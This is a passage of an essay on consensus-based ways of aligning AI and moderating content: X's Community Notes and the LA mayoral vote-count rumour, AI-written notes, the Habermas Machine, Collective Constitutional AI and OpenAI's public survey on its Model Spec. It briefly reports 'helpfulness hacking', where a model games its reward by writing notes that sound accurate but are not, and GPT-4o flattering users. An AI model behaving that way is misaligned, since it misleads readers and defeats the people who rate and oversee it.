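*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim made on X after the June 2026 primary election for mayor of Los Angeles. Posts said that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before his. Across the two updates, he gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. County records showed this, and a federal prosecutor appointed under Donald Trump called the claim false.

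DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked the claim, but X published none of the 60. The notes had received plenty of ratings, but the raters hadn't reached agreement. She concludes that the system may show only whether people who disagree about a claim can agree on a note, not whether the claim is true.

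A wider count suggests the case wasn't unusual. On 19 October 2026, the media watchdog NewsGuard examined 189 posts on X that spread false claims about the coming American midterm elections. By the next day, 176 of them (93.1%) still displayed no note. That figure is a share of posts, many of which repeated the same claim, although NewsGuard and several news reports describe it as a share of false claims. The count also doesn't show how many of the 176 posts had accurate notes that raters blocked and how many had no accurate notes at all.

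In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, together with data on political opinion in 13 countries. They found that the algorithm's viewpoint scale captures the main political divide in each country. The system therefore works as its designers intended, and it leaves the most polarising posts uncorrected as a result. Requiring agreement across viewpoints helps people trust a note but also keeps notes off those posts, a problem that de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) call *The trust-consensus paradox*.

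A defender of bridging can reply that a correction does little good if half its readers dismiss it as propaganda. Twitter's surveys partly support this reply, since the notes did change what people believed. But readers may treat a missing note as a sign that nobody could refute the post. On questions that official records can settle, such as a vote count, a platform could check the records and use raters only to choose the clearest wording. European fact-checkers similarly suggested to the Oversight Board that certified fact-checkers get a fast lane.

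### Notes written by AI

Since late 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which people still rate. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the American think tank R Street, reports that 27 AI accounts had enrolled by March 2026. AI-written notes needed 304 ratings for each one that succeeded, compared with 908 for notes by people. If AI systems write about the same subjects as people do, the same number of volunteer ratings yields about three times as many successful notes when AI systems write them.

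AI systems that write notes may not choose the same subjects as human writers. A writer who loses the right to submit notes after too many failures does better by correcting a fake photograph of a shark than an election rumour. So the AI systems can be more efficient but still not help much where notes are most often missing. The Oversight Board also says that systems with similar training could make notes more alike and crowd out minority views. Meta told the Board that it doesn't plan to accept notes submitted by AI systems.

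Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose training language models on the volunteers' ratings. Their paper, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, calls the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a note and use these predictions to calculate the note's helpfulness score. Training would raise that score instead of the average rating.

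Bridging and average approval can favour different answers when one camp is larger. Suppose 70% of a town supports a levy and 30% opposes it, and a chatbot can either recommend the levy or set out its costs and benefits. The recommendation pleases 98% of supporters and 10% of opponents, while the neutral answer pleases 70% of each. Average approval is 71.6% for the recommendation and 70% for the neutral answer, so training on it favours the recommendation. Bridging gives the two camps equal weight, so it favours the neutral answer by 70% to 54%.

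But the same method can reward vagueness about facts. If all supporters accept that the levy costs $120 but only 30% of opponents do, the correct answer averages 65% across the two camps. An answer that says "estimates vary" and satisfies 75% of each camp would beat it. Switching from the Borda rule to bridging doesn't remove this weakness.

Li and colleagues warn of a related danger, "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to raise its predicted score by writing notes that sound neutral and well sourced but aren't accurate. Premise 6 is therefore as doubtful as in ordinary training, because the model is still trained to win people's approval. They also expect a simple version of the method to produce bland notes, and suggest rewarding new styles and approaches as well as high scores. People would still rate every note before publication, and other AI systems could help by arguing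 for and against it. These are still proposals, and too many AI-written notes could leave volunteers without enough time to rate each one carefully.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citation-based comparisons between scientific papers, which isn't bridging. A paper can collect many citations from a single school of thought, so this signal doesn't require agreement between people who usually disagree.

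### A machine that drafts common ground

Bridging finds existing approval, but discussion can also create it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for groups of people who disagree. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that legitimate decisions come from free discussion among equals.

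Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether the voting age should be lowered. A language model uses these opinions to draft several statements for the whole group. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting method called the Schulze rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised statement.

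The Schulze rule chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In a group of five, three people who share a first choice therefore always get it, so the voting rule gives the other two little protection. Those two influence the result mostly through the drafting and the criticisms. Tessler and colleagues analysed the statements' wording and found that successful ones included dissenting views while still respecting the majority's position.

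In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each group acted as a mediator and also wrote statements. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators with no professional training. Discussion with the machine raised agreement within groups by about eight percentage points on average. The study had 5,734 participants in total, and its main results held in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

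The method strengthens premise 2, because people's opinions and criticisms include the reasons that a pairwise comparison leaves out. A resident can write that she would accept the levy if low-income households didn't have to pay it, and the next draft can include that condition. But the machine doesn't check facts, so a group may converge on a statement based on a false figure. The machine also selects drafts by predicted approval, so a vague statement might win. Agreement could therefore rise because people understood each other better, or because each side could read the same words in its own way.

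### Writing a constitution with the public

The Habermas Machine produces a statement for a group to read. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used public input to train a language model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI system should follow. They chose participants to resemble the adult population in age, gender, income and region.

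The participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. For each group, it calculates

(people who agree + 1) / (people who voted + 2)

and then multiplies the groups' results together. Suppose two groups of 100 people vote on two statements. If 70 people in each group agree with the first, it scores 0.48. If 98 people in one group and 40 in the other agree with the second, it scores 0.39, although its total support is almost the same.

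The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, the list of principles that Constitutional AI uses. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and access for people with disabilities.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution. The two performed about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. It also tended to reframe contentious questions in a positive way where the other model refused. The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it noticeably less capable. To find out whether the public would prefer the resulting model, researchers would still need to ask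 a new sample of people to use both.

Requiring agreement left a question unresolved here too. One proposed statement was that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough support from both groups, so the constitution included neither. A model still has to respond when someone asks about a curfew or a compulsory vaccine, and where the constitution gives no guidance, its response depends on the rest of its training. On X, a post stays uncorrected when participants don't agree. In both cases, the outcome depends on a default that the participants didn't choose.

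Principles apply to everybody, so voting on them can help with premise 7, just as the residents' vote on letters to the council can. But voters need to know about effects such as the clerk being overworked, and most Polis participants vote on a few dozen short statements without hearing any evidence about them.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI tried a cheaper form of consultation in August 2025, which it described in *Collective alignment: public input on our Model Spec*. More than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible answers to prompts on contested subjects and explained their rankings. OpenAI then compared their views with the guidelines in its Model Spec.

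OpenAI reported that people mostly agreed with its Model Spec. Where they disagreed, it used their rankings and explanations to draft changes. Its staff adopted some and rejected or postponed others, including proposals on political content tailored to particular audiences and on erotica for adults. OpenAI also released the data so other researchers can check its interpretation.

The survey is closer to ordinary rating than to deliberation, because participants didn't discuss the questions or respond to one another. One improvement on the usual method is that the comparisons led to changes in a public document, which people can read and criticise, instead of being used to train a reward model. However, the 1,000 participants were spread over many countries, and most countries had too few to show what their public thinks.

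### Who asks, and who has to listen

Organisers influence all these results before anyone votes. Tessler and colleagues chose their groups' questions, and OpenAI chose the prompts and answers that people ranked. Huang and colleagues supplied some opening statements and removed unsuitable or repetitive ones. After the vote, they also rewrote the winners for use in training a model. Each step may be reasonable, but a town that asks "How should our chatbot promote the levy?" will get different principles from one that asks whether it should discuss the levy at all.

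Polis partly answers this objection, because participants can add statements that the organisers didn't think of. Organisers can also publish what they removed and why. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want public influence to begin much earlier, with the decision whether to build a system for a given purpose. They also want the people a system affects to have a say in its data, its labels and what it learns to maximise. They suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could settle how much weight each group gets. Someone would still have to set up that council, so the choice of a fair procedure again depends on an earlier choice. Their paper offers a framework for analysing such decisions but doesn't test it.

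Another objection is that consultation may change a document without changing the model. GPT-4o, for example, flattered its users despite the Model Spec's rule against it. The best reply comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained two models and measured the differences between them. A developer who adopts a public principle could do the same and publish how often the model follows it before and after the change. Later training that rewards something else may weaken even a well-tested principle, so the developer would have to repeat the test with each new model.

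None of these exercises bound the company that ran it. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited the public experiment, but the company itself chose which principle to adopt. The much longer constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 came mainly from its own staff, with comments from outside experts, and not from a public vote. Bachmann and colleagues point to the Democracy Levels Framework, which ranks arrangements from minimal consultation to substantial collective control. The experiments so far are near the consultation end of such a scale.

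Companies have some reason to keep the final say, since they are responsible for what their models do and a panel that meets for a weekend might approve something dangerous or illegal. On some questions, a company could still rule out the options it considers unsafe and promise to adopt whatever the public chooses from the rest. This approach would suit the question of whether a chatbot should recommend how to vote on a levy, since a company could accept either answer. On other questions, it could promise to publish its reasons whenever it rejects a panel's recommendation.

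Advocates of citizens' panels want a randomly chosen group to study an AI constitution for weeks, question experts and then propose or approve its principles. Ireland used a similar method for its abortion law. An assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens and a chair recommended reform in 2017, and voters approved a constitutional change by 66% to 34% the following year. The referendum gave the result an authority that the assembly couldn't have given it alone. A chatbot with users in 100 countries has no electorate that could approve a panel's proposals, though a national panel could advise a legislature that can bind companies.

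Premise 5 is also less likely to hold if the panel's decisions are binding. Members of an advisory panel have little to gain by misrepresenting their views, because the company may ignore the panel. If a panel's principles will govern what a chatbot tells millions of voters, political parties have a reason to lobby its members, and members have a reason to reject reasonable compromises in the hope of getting more. Organisers can keep names private until the panel has finished and let members vote by secret ballot. Neither measure stops a member from exaggerating on her own, and secrecy makes it harder for everyone else to judge whether the procedure was fair.
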